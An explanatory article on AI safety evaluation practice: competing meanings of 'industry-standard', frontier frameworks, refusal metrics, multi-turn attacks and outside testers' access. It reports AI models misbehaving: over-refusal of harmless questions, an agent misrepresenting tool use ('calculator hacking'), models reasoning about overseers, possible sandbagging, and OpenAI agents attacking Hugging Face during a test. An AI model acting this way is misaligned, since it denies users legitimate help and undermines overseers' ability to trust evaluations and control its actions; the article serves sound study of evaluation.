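# What counts as industry-standard AI safety evaluation, and who decides

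## What does "industry-standard" evaluation mean?

An AI safety evaluation is a planned test of whether an AI system can do something harmful, whether it tends to, or whether the protections around it work. AI companies, specialist evaluators, watchdog groups, journalists and governments all run these tests, but they disagree about which methods count as accepted practice.

The disagreement became public in June 2026, when WIRED reported that Meta's contractors had spent months testing rival chatbots through fake accounts, posing as children. Meta's spokesperson called such testing "a responsible, industry-standard practice", according to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, said the project was "outside what is usually described as 'industry standard' evaluation".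 She had read sample prompts and a summary of the work, according to Ticong's *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (2026).

Two conflicting claims about whether a test is "industry-standard" may not contradict each other, because the term can refer to what most companies do, what published guidance recommends, what a standards body has adopted, or what the law requires. A test can meet one of these definitions but not another.

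### Four meanings of "standard"

Common practice is what most companies in a field do, whether or not anyone has written it down. Comparing a new model with a competitor's seems to be an example. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models because OpenAI's engineers had used Claude in the run-up to releasing GPT-5. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI's communications chief, Hannah Wong, responded that it was "industry standard to evaluate other AI systems". Anthropic objected that OpenAI had broken its contract terms, which forbid using Claude to build a competing product. But The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which it also described as standard in the industry. Since the two companies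 agreed on this even during a dispute, they are probably right that the practice is common, though both had an interest in saying so and neither gave figures for how many companies do it.

Whether a practice counts as common also depends on how broadly one describes it. OpenAI's tests of Claude reportedly ranged from coding and creative writing to self-harm and child sexual abuse material, so the grim subject matter of Meta's prompts had a precedent. But OpenAI ran its tests through developer access, an interface that lets software send requests straight to a model. Such tests are not evidence that companies also test each other through the accounts of invented children.

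Best-practice guidance is a published document that recommends how to do something but binds nobody. One example is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote for outside evaluators and published in July 2026. The Network brings together the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya.

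A practice can be common in a field and still go against its guidance. Evaluators often adjust their prompts and settings to get the best out of a model. The Network tells them to make these adjustments on one set of questions and report the final score on another, because the score on the first set will overstate the model's ability. It calls failing to keep the two sets separate "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in this kind of work. An evaluator who makes this mistake could truthfully say that many colleagues do the same, but the result would still be unreliable.

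A consensus standard is a document that a recognised standards body has adopted through a formal procedure of drafts, comments and votes. The best-known example in AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2023. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks and what records they keep. An auditor can certify a company against it. But it does not specify which prompts a tester should send to a chatbot or how many bad answers are too many, so a certified company can still run a poor test.

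Of the four, only a legal requirement binds a company whether or not it agrees. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. A voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, goes into more detail. The Network points out that the Code calls for evaluations with internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test), external validity (the result carries over to real use) and reproducibility (someone else can get the same result). The duty applies to the developer's own model, so a company cannot meet it by testing a competitor's. Nor does a general legal requirement to evaluate make every method of evaluation lawful.

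### Kinds of test

Practice is more settled for some kinds of tests than others. For example, the Network's guidance covers only automated evaluations. Six terms come up often.

- An automated benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that software scores, often with a second language model as the grader. Example: several hundred graduate-level science questions with known answers.
- Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail. Example: a tester leads a chatbot through a long conversation that wears down its refusals a little at a time.
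- A capability test measures what a model is able to do. Example: an evaluator gives the model a practice computer network and sees whether it can break in.
- A propensity test measures how a model tends to behave. Example: an evaluator gives an AI agent a task it cannot finish and records how often it reports success anyway.
- A safeguard test checks the protections around a model, such as refusals, filters and age settings. Example: a tester whose account gives an age of 13 asks a chatbot how to hide an eating disorder.
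- A human uplift study asks whether people do better with the model than without it. Example: two groups of novices plan the same laboratory procedure, one with a chatbot and one with internet search alone, and experts mark both sets of plans.

These six terms can overlap. "Automated" describes how the scoring works and "red teaming" describes the tester's approach, while the other four describe what the tester wants to find out. For example, Meta's contractors used red teaming to test safeguards when they sent a rival's chatbot thousands of prompts in the voice of a child in crisis.

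How a test should be run depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to know the most a model can do may have reason to switch its safeguards off, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. A test of the safeguards themselves needs them on. The Network therefore asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on and to justify the choice.

How the prompts are chosen also affects what the resulting number means. Axios reported that an expert witness in New Mexico Attorney General Raúl Torrez's case against Meta said the company's chatbots broke its own content policies almost two thirds of the time. The witness, Damon McCoy of New York University, was citing Meta's internal red-teaming results from June 2025, which put the failure rate at 66.8% for child sexual exploitation, 63.6% for a category that combined sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate, and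 54.8% for suicide and self-harm. Red teamers choose prompts that they hope will get through, so these figures measure how well the protections held up against people trying to break them. They don't measure how often a teenager would get such replies in an ordinary chat, though "two thirds of the time" is easily read that way.

In all six kinds, a tester can examine either a model or a product. The ChatGPT that consumers use is a language model plus the filters, account settings and warnings OpenAI has put around it. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) tested products when it audited ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Claude and Meta AI with multi-step attacks. It considered the categories of harm in a Canadian online-safety bill, and presented its audit as the first systematic one of its type. A tester who uses the developer interface may never encounter the age settings that a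 child's account would trigger. A company that says it tests its competitors' systems could therefore mean either of two very different tests.

### Kinds of tester

Developers do most of the testing of their own systems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes the usual two stages of testing for severe risks. A company's own staff first check whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, for example in helping someone build a biological weapon. If it has, the company adds protections, and staff test whether those work well enough to go ahead. These staff know the system best and also have the most at stake in the result.

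A paid contractor adds labor or expertise but follows the client's instructions. The Frontier Model Forum calls this supplementation and says such outsiders are not typically there to examine the company's own assessment. For example, a biologist who writes test questions for a developer improves the test but does not make it independent.

An invited outsider tests a model with the developer's agreement, using its own methods. The Forum's examples include METR, which measures how well models carry out AI research and other long tasks unaided, and Apollo Research, which looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against the people in charge of it. The Forum also describes a more limited role called confirmation, in which outsiders re-run the developer's tests or check whether its conclusions follow from its evidence, without designing anything new.

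Some testers evaluate AI systems without being invited. *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (O'Brien and Ortutay, August 2025) describes a watchdog group whose researchers asked ChatGPT questions as 13-year-olds might. The chatbot explained how to get drunk and how to conceal an eating disorder, and it wrote a suicide letter to the child's parents when asked. The Associated Press, which employs both reporters, reviewed more than three hours of the exchanges.

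A tester can belong to two of these groups at once, which is partly why the Meta affair is confusing. Covalen, the firm that managed the project, was Meta's paid contractor, but it tested chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Character.AI without an invitation from those companies. Companies often hire contractors to test AI systems, but that doesn't show whether they usually send disguised contractors to test another company's product.

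### What the developers' own body wrote

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta later joined. If the largest developers had agreed on a standard for outside testing, the Forum would be the natural place to find it. On 4 August 2025, within days of OpenAI's remark that testing rivals was "industry standard", the Forum published an account of third-party assessment. It described the contents as "current and emerging practices rather than prescribed standards", which it said did not exist at that time.

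OpenAI and the Forum could both have been right, since OpenAI was talking about what companies do and the Forum about rules that somebody has set. But the Forum's account is limited even as a record of common practice, because it covers approaches that various members "used or considered", including some that no member has yet used. The Forum wrote that its members often differ in what they want from outside assessors and how they work with them, that few organisations can do the job rigorously and securely, and that the lack of technical standards makes it hard to compare different assessors' results.

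The statement covers only severe risks from the most advanced models and outsiders whom a developer has engaged. The Forum set aside general auditing and regulatory compliance, and it did not discuss covert tests of a competitor's consumer app. It acknowledged that other industries have a large body of testing standards and planned to map its own terms onto those later. The Network's 2026 guidance has since filled part of the gap, but it is only advisory.

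### How companies use the label

Because so little is laid down, companies mostly use the word "standard" as a defence, as Meta did with the press in June 2026. Fourteen months earlier, Wall Street Journal reporters had tested Meta's own chatbots with accounts labelled as underage and drawn them into sexual role-play. According to DailyAI's *Meta's AI Chatbots Exposed* (2025), Meta called the exercise "manipulative and unrepresentative" of typical user behaviour. That objection is weak against a test of safeguards, which are there for atypical users too, although it would be fair against a claim about how often such conversations happen. It is also weak because Meta's contractors later sent rivals' chatbots prompts that were no more typical.

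In June 2026 Anthropic was contesting US export controls on its Fable 5 and Mythos models. The government had cited a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's refusals. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and would probably draw similar abilities out of other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as writing that "if this standard was applied across the industry", new releases would essentially stop at every leading developer. "Standard" here means the amount of failure a government will tolerate before it acts, and Anthropic argued that no competitor could meet it either. If true, that is a good reason to think the rule would be very disruptive and that it treated one company unequally, but it does not show that the weakness was harmless.

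The word "standard" can shift from one practice to another within the same testimony. On 30 April 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, that is, used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own. Musk said that AI companies generally do this to one another and that xAI had "partly" done so. He later told the court, "It is standard practice to use other AIs to validate your ...", according to TechRound, which cites a Reuters report. Validating a model means checking it against another, which is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic had both called standard in 2025. Anthropic's terms, however, forbid using its models' output to train a rival's. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) described distillation as common but less and less accepted, and noted that the US government had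 accused China of industrial espionage for doing it.

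## Which safety tests do AI companies run, and do those tests measure what they claim?

The largest AI companies follow roughly the same steps with a new model. They run the two stages of testing that the Frontier Model Forum describes, decide whether to release the model, and publish a report. But each company decides for itself which dangers to look for, how much ability is too much, and what evidence is good enough, so two companies can follow common practice and learn very different things about their models.

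### From capability test to release

A frontier framework is a company's published policy on severe risks. It lists the risks the company tests for and what the company will do if a model reaches a given level of danger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels, High and Critical.

In August 2026, OpenAI thought that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, so it gathered more evidence and ran more tests. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a Critical model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical, and the rating required the company to add stronger safeguards.

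OpenAI can still release a model it rates Critical, though it may limit who can use it. In November 2026 it rated another model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical and offered it only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classified as high severity. This is unusually good evidence of a dangerous ability because people outside OpenAI assessed the flaws. Evidence that a model lacks an ability is much harder to get, since a failed attempt may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough.

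Testing starts well before the public sees a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the work into three stages. During research, staff keep the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. When employees start using it, OpenAI tests its alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend) and monitors it closely. When customers get it, OpenAI adds protections against misuse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also describes a review that takes place before the company's own staff use a model.

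Developers publish the results with the model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers tests of the model's safeguards, its effect on users' wellbeing, its honesty and its behavior as an agent. It also reports on sabotage, on reward hacking (getting a passing score by a shortcut) and on whether the model can tell it is being tested. Only the last group of tests in the card, for dangerous capabilities, comes from Anthropic's frontier framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

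### Each company chooses its own risks

Companies have a lot of discretion over which risks their safety frameworks cover. OpenAI's framework used to include persuasion, meaning a model's power to change people's beliefs. OpenAI removed it in April 2025, leaving biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. It said it would address persuasion through its usage rules and by investigating misuse, which mostly happen after release. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own Frontier Safety Framework. No industry norm required either company to include or exclude persuasion.

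OpenAI's choice seems to have lasted, since the company still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework when it rated Astra in September 2026. But *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after Astra came close to the Critical level. In the breach, OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs.

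The other companies' lists overlap with OpenAI's but don't match it. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. xAI's August 2025 framework covered malicious use and loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human direction. Anthropic has thresholds for models that could automate AI research and for models that could help develop new biological or chemical weapons, and it assesses the risk of misaligned models in high-stakes settings.

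None of these lists includes the subjects Meta's contractors asked rival chatbots about, such as suicide and eating disorders, so a company can fully follow its framework without testing how its chatbot responds to a 13-year-old. Companies do test for those harms, but usually as part of content safety, without the thresholds that a framework sets for severe risks. Google's documents for its Gemini models, for example, report on content safety and advanced capabilities separately, according to Business Standard.

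Companies also differ in what they publish and how firmly they commit to it. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months in addition to its system cards. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi concludes that the new policy is a plan with no real commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time. He also notes that Anthropic now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks every developer should have to do.

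By August, Anthropic had revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. There can be good reasons to revise a threshold, such as finding that the old one described the danger badly. But a reader who sees that a model is "below the threshold" in two successive reports can't assume that it passed the same test twice.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an outside critique posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, examined reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its main complaint was that the companies rarely explain why their results imply safety. The models often did well on tests of dangerous knowledge, especially in biology and cyberattacks, but the companies concluded that the risk was acceptable without saying what result would have changed their minds. The complaint is now weaker for cyberattacks, because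 OpenAI says that its best models do have the dangerous ability. It still applies whenever a company argues from test scores that a model falls short of a threshold.

### What a refusal rate leaves out

A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. A thermometer is a valid measure of temperature but not of illness, even though the two often go together. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) applies this criterion to the company's own practice. When Anthropic calls a model safer than the last one, it writes, "we mean that it scored better on a set of evals someone built."

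One common score is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model turns down. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic objects to this score because a model could do very well on it by refusing every question about suicide. Such a model would fail the people who most need help, because it would never direct them to a person who could give it. Anthropic therefore wants developers to measure both how often a model goes along with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

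*RefusalBench*, a set of biology questions for testing language models, shows how large the second kind of failure can be. Nine of the tested models refuse at least 95% of clearly dangerous questions, so a test with only those questions would rate all nine about equally safe. But the share of harmless questions they refuse ranges from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6.

The benchmark combines the two rates in a measure called Youden's J:

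J = (share of dangerous questions refused) − (share of harmless questions refused)

A model that refuses everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a model that refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 scores at least 0.95 − 0.03 = 0.92. Kimi K2.6 can't score above 1 − 0.91 = 0.09, even if it refuses every dangerous question. J is clearly better than the refusal rate, but it weighs the two errors equally. That may be wrong in biology, where one dangerous answer could matter far more than many needless refusals. J also counts every refusal of a dangerous question as a success, which would include Anthropic's suicide example, where the danger is real but refusing is the wrong response.

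Even a perfect score on a test of a model's answers wouldn't show whether those answers make a difference to what people can do. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should focus on human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people compared with the tools they already have. A chatbot that recites a dangerous fact from a textbook would fail many tests of its answers but might give no uplift at all. A model can also pass those tests and still give uplift by patiently helping with many harmless-looking steps. Uplift studies need human participants, so they take longer and cost far more than benchmarks, which is probably why developers run fewer of them.

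### One prompt or many

Many safety tests send a model a single prompt and grade the reply, but people who want something harmful tend to keep going after a refusal. Anthropic gives the example of a user who is preparing a romance scam and presents it as an effort to help a recently widowed relative find a partner with money. Each question looks innocent, and the user's intent is clear only from the whole conversation. According to Business Standard, Anthropic addresses this by having a second AI model play the user and respond to what the tested model says. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point.

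The security company Cisco sent 15 models from five developers about 30,000 single prompts, and about 7,000 more within 1,456 longer conversations. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, single-prompt attacks succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time, depending on the model, and the longer attacks between 8% and 88%. The two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the 15 models.

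Single-prompt tests and longer attacks ranked the models differently, and three models did worse against single prompts. A reader therefore can't correct for longer attacks by raising every single-prompt score by about the same amount. *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes the gap between the two methods as wide enough to misrank leading models, so a buyer who picks the safest model from a table of single-prompt scores may pick the wrong one.

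Cisco has a commercial interest in its conclusion that companies need protections outside the model, because it sells them. It also tested models rather than products, so its figures don't show how often an attack on ChatGPT or Gemini would work. Still, Cisco's commercial interest doesn't explain why the models' ranking changed, and Anthropic reached the same view of single-prompt tests even though its own models do very well on them.

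### Settings, graders and sample sizes

The same model can also get different scores in different products. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* reports how often Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledges other points of view on political questions. The figure was 41.4% through the developer interface and 60.2% on claude.ai, the consumer site, where the model has a standing instruction to be even-handed. The older Sonnet 5 scored 45.7% and 52.9%, so the new model was slightly worse through the developer interface and clearly better on claude.ai.

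Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* tells researchers who apply for its grants not to use the developer interface to measure risk in a consumer chatbot. That is a reason to test through ordinary accounts, as watchdogs and Meta's contractors did, but it has no bearing on whether the testers should have had permission.

Language models that grade answers can miss harmful content and give higher marks to longer answers and to models from their own developer. A grader may also pass a reply because it opens with a warning, even if dangerous instructions follow. Anthropic recommends checking the grader's marks against human experts' marks and grading with a different model from the one being tested. Its grant guidance lists a model that "grades itself or its relatives" among the common faults.

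The guidance also suggests at least 1,000 separate items for a simple single-prompt test and at least 100 for a test made of long conversations. If a model gives a harmful answer 5% of the time, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one) is about 2.2 percentage points on 100 prompts and 0.7 on 1,000. With 100 prompts, a fall from 5% to 3% between two versions of a model could easily be luck, and a developer could honestly mistake it for an improvement.

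Benchmarks outside the companies have similar faults. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models. Many aimed to measure abstract qualities, such as safety or reasoning, without a definition that researchers agree on. All of these benchmarks had passed peer review, so publication doesn't guarantee that a test measures what its name suggests.

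### Can a test predict what happens after release?

The most direct way to check a safety test is to compare its results with how the model behaves after release. OpenAI can do this because it has records of what its models did in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) compares a new method with one of the company's standard tests. All eleven authors work at OpenAI, and they studied its models using its private data.

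Their method, Deployment Simulation, starts from real conversations with an older model. The researchers remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. A grading model then counts how often the replies fall into each of 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools the model used, and these counts serve as the forecast. After release, the researchers repeat the count on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

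The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real figures, although they had updated the method after that model's release. They already had the results for the earlier models.

The standard test, Challenging Prompts, consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and OpenAI reports its results in system cards. Researchers tested how well Challenging Prompts and another method, Deployment Simulation, predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Deployment Simulation got the direction right 92% of the time and Challenging Prompts 54%, barely better than chance.

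The key points at the top of The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* omit the conditions on the 92% figure. The comparison includes only categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and only the kinds of banned content that Challenging Prompts covers. With the other categories included, Deployment Simulation's figure falls to 84%. More importantly, a company deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet know which categories will change by that much.

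A better test of Deployment Simulation's practical value is whether it predicts rates more accurately than simply assuming they won't change. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed a lot, but in only 3 of the 9 where they hardly changed. The method therefore seems more useful for warning of large changes than for predicting exact rates.

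The method's largest error was in forecasting "calculator hacking", the researchers' name for a habit in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers found that their method would have caught this habit before GPT-5.1's release. But for GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which engineers may be able to fix.

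Two limits will be harder to remove. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of one million, so the method is weakest on the severe risks that frontier frameworks cover. A GPT-5 model also graded the answers of other GPT-5 models, the circular arrangement that Anthropic warns against. The researchers reused graders that OpenAI had already validated, but if the whole family of models misses the same failures, the forecast and the real count could both be too low and still agree.

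Challenging Prompts may be a good test of how a model performs on hard cases, and the 54% doesn't show otherwise. Like the red-teaming figures in the New Mexico case against Meta, its scores measure performance on those cases. But readers of a system card are likely to take its scores as a guide to ordinary use.

### Models that recognise a test

A test also loses value if the model can tell it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave finished transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test, searched the tested model's written reasoning for statements that it was being evaluated, and looked for what they call metagaming, which is reasoning about how the overseers work.

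| Measure | Tests of alignment | Tests of capability | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy labels the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Model's reasoning mentions an evaluation | 1.2–26.8% | none found | 0.018% |
| Model's reasoning shows metagaming | 61.9–76.0% | 0.84% at the lowest | 0.12% |

In Deployment Simulation, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real conversations, so this is the method's clearest advantage over standard tests.

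The top row of the table shows only that a copy of the model can spot a test when asked to, not that the tested model was thinking about being tested. The copy mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. The metagaming figures are more worrying, because the model thought about its overseers in most of the alignment tests without being prompted to.

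Anthropic has the same concern about its own models. Its August 2026 risk report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks a model could also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, perhaps to improve its chances of release. A model looks safer than it is if it behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, or if it hides what it can do. Because both errors make models look safer, running more tests of the same kind would not cancel them out.

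It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) is a benchmark that tests models both in chat and in control of a simulated robot. On hazardous tasks where the model's reasoning was visible, models suspected a test in 19% of the single-prompt runs and 6% of the runs where they controlled the robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of these cases, acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where it suspected a test and 39% of the runs where it did not. This difference is consistent with models behaving better when they suspect a test, but it may also arise because the most blatantly dangerous tasks look most like tests, and a model would be more careful with those anyway.

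A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always act more cautiously, either. In one run, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct response, then guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done" and poured the liquid. It guessed wrong, but because it was trying to work out what the examiner wanted, the run would be weak evidence of what it would do in a real laboratory even if it had guessed right.

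### What widespread use is evidence of

A test method can spread because it is cheap, because it gives a single number, or because a company needs figures to compare with its competitors', and these reasons have little to do with accuracy. Cisco named HarmBench, AILuminate and TrustLLM as widely used safety benchmarks that rely on single prompts. Single-prompt attacks ranked the 15 models it tested in a different order from longer attacks. If a company says it ran the usual tests, that is a reason to believe it did not design an easy test of its own, but only weak evidence that the tests can support the claim it bases on them.

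Wide use of a test has some value in itself, because it helps people find the test's faults, compare models and follow changes over time. The faults of refusal rates are well known partly because so many developers have reported these rates. But knowing a test's faults only helps if developers then change the test, or at least stop drawing conclusions it can't support.

Developers can reply, with good reason, that their own teams know their systems best. Staff can test a model throughout training and fix a weakness before anyone outside sees it. They can also read the model's full reasoning and see how customers use it. Williams and colleagues measured this last advantage by repeating their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.75 with OpenAI's recent private data and 2.44 with the public data.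 When they also hid the model's reasoning from the grader, because outsiders usually can't see it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though that difference could be chance.

In this study, the insiders' advantage came more from access to data than from any special understanding of the model. A company could share some of that access with invited testers, but it decides how much. The reply also doesn't address the staff's stake in the result. As a partial remedy, Williams and colleagues suggest that developers publish their forecasts in the system card before release and the real rates afterwards. Outsiders would still have to trust the company's count, but they could see large errors, such as a forecast that was wrong by a factor of 21.

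## What may invited outside testers see, do and publish?

When a developer invites outsiders to test a model, the two sides agree on which version the outsiders can use, how long they can use it, and what they can publish. These terms limit what the test can find. An evaluator who has a finished model for four days can't answer the same questions as one who has the training records for four months, though a company could describe both evaluations as independent assessments.

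### Three purposes of an outside test

The Frontier Model Forum divides outside assessments by purpose into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own tests and reasoning. OpenAI asked for a review of its methods when it launched gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and retrain. To test how dangerous a retrained version could be, OpenAI retrained the model for harmful purposes itself and checked whether it reached the High level of the company's framework in areas such as biology and cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says outside assessors reviewed this work for several weeks. OpenAI changed its retraining procedure in response and explained why it didn't adopt some of the recommendations.

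A review like this can show that a company tested for the wrong thing or drew too strong a conclusion. But as the Forum acknowledges, someone who only reviews the design of an experiment won't catch a mistake in how the company ran it. Re-running the experiment can catch such mistakes, but it requires a nearly identical model and full documentation, down to the exact prompts, which are often hard to get. OpenAI chose a review because few organisations outside the big AI companies have the equipment to repeat the retraining. That is a fair reason, but the outsiders still had to take the raw results on trust.

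In a robustness assessment, outsiders use their own methods to check whether a safety claim holds. For GPT-5, METR measured how long a task the model could complete, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology skills, ran its own virology test. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.6 Sol for deception, scheming and sabotage in July 2026 and, according to its list of *Scheming research*, compared the model with earlier pre-release versions. If outsiders reach the developer's conclusion with different methods, it probably doesn't depend on a quirk of the developer's test. If they find less danger than the developer did, they may just have had less time or practice with the model.

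Supplementation adds skills or labor that the developer lacks. For example, OpenAI asked a panel of experts to try their own biology scenarios on "helpful-only" versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which answer even harmful requests. The experts scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. They could notice useful advice that a fixed set of questions would miss, but they only estimated what a novice could do with it. A human uplift study would have had novices try.

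The Forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold, while a model close to one might also need a robustness assessment. This saves effort, but the developer's own tests usually determine how close the model is. If those tests miss a dangerous ability, the developer may also request too limited a check.

### What testers can use

Companies sometimes let outsiders test a model before it is finished. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model (copies saved during development) as well as the release candidates. It named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the US and UK government institutes among the testers it worked with.

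Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint is too late for some of the worst risks. A company's own staff may use a model long before the public does, and a misaligned model could use that time to tamper with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on things a tester can't learn from the model, such as whether the company monitors every place the model runs. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do the deeper testing itself. But the Hugging Face attack supports the argument, since OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during one of the company's own tests.

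Testers may also get a version with fewer protections. OpenAI let organisations test GPT-5's cyber and biology skills with and without its safety measures. In June 2026, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, which apparently lacked the usual safeguards.

METR could also read Sol's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Several organisations that tested GPT-5 had this access too. OpenAI explains that reading the chain of thought can reveal when a model deliberately does badly on a test, which may be impossible to tell from the answers alone.

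OpenAI also gave METR a setup guide for its harness, the software that lets a model use tools, keep track of a long task and recover from mistakes. In its 2026 guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI points out that the harness can change a system's performance, so a tester who builds a poor one may underestimate the model. Developers have far more practice with their own harnesses, and a setup guide lets them share some of that experience with little effort.

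Time may be the scarcest resource for outside testers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some testers get days instead of weeks before a release. Researchers often share a single access point with a limit on requests, so they can't run large tests in the time they have. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before it comes out.

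### AEF-1, a minimum for evaluators

Several evaluation organisations have responded to these conditions by adopting AEF-1, a standard from an industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum. It sets out "minimum operating conditions" for an outside evaluation and lists questions about them and about conflicts of interest. The Forum isn't a recognised standards body, so AEF-1 is closer to best-practice guidance than to a consensus standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, though adopting either is voluntary.

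OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release, according to SecureBio's disclosure. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, but then got only four business days. Under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

A short test can find a real danger, but finding nothing in four days is weak evidence that there is none. Readers can't allow for this if the system card names the evaluator but omits the length of the test.

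AEF-1 gives evaluators a common way to disclose bad conditions but no power to demand better ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Without such a law, an evaluator can insist on 20 days only if it is willing to lose access.

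### Payment and publication

OpenAI offers to pay all of its outside assessors, either directly or by covering the cost of using its models, though some decline. The company says payment never depends on the result, which removes the most obvious incentive to please it. Evaluators may still want to please OpenAI so that it invites them back.

METR said in one of its reports that it doesn't take payment from AI companies or their employees, but that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". An evaluator that declines payment is therefore still not fully independent if it needs a company's permission to do its work.

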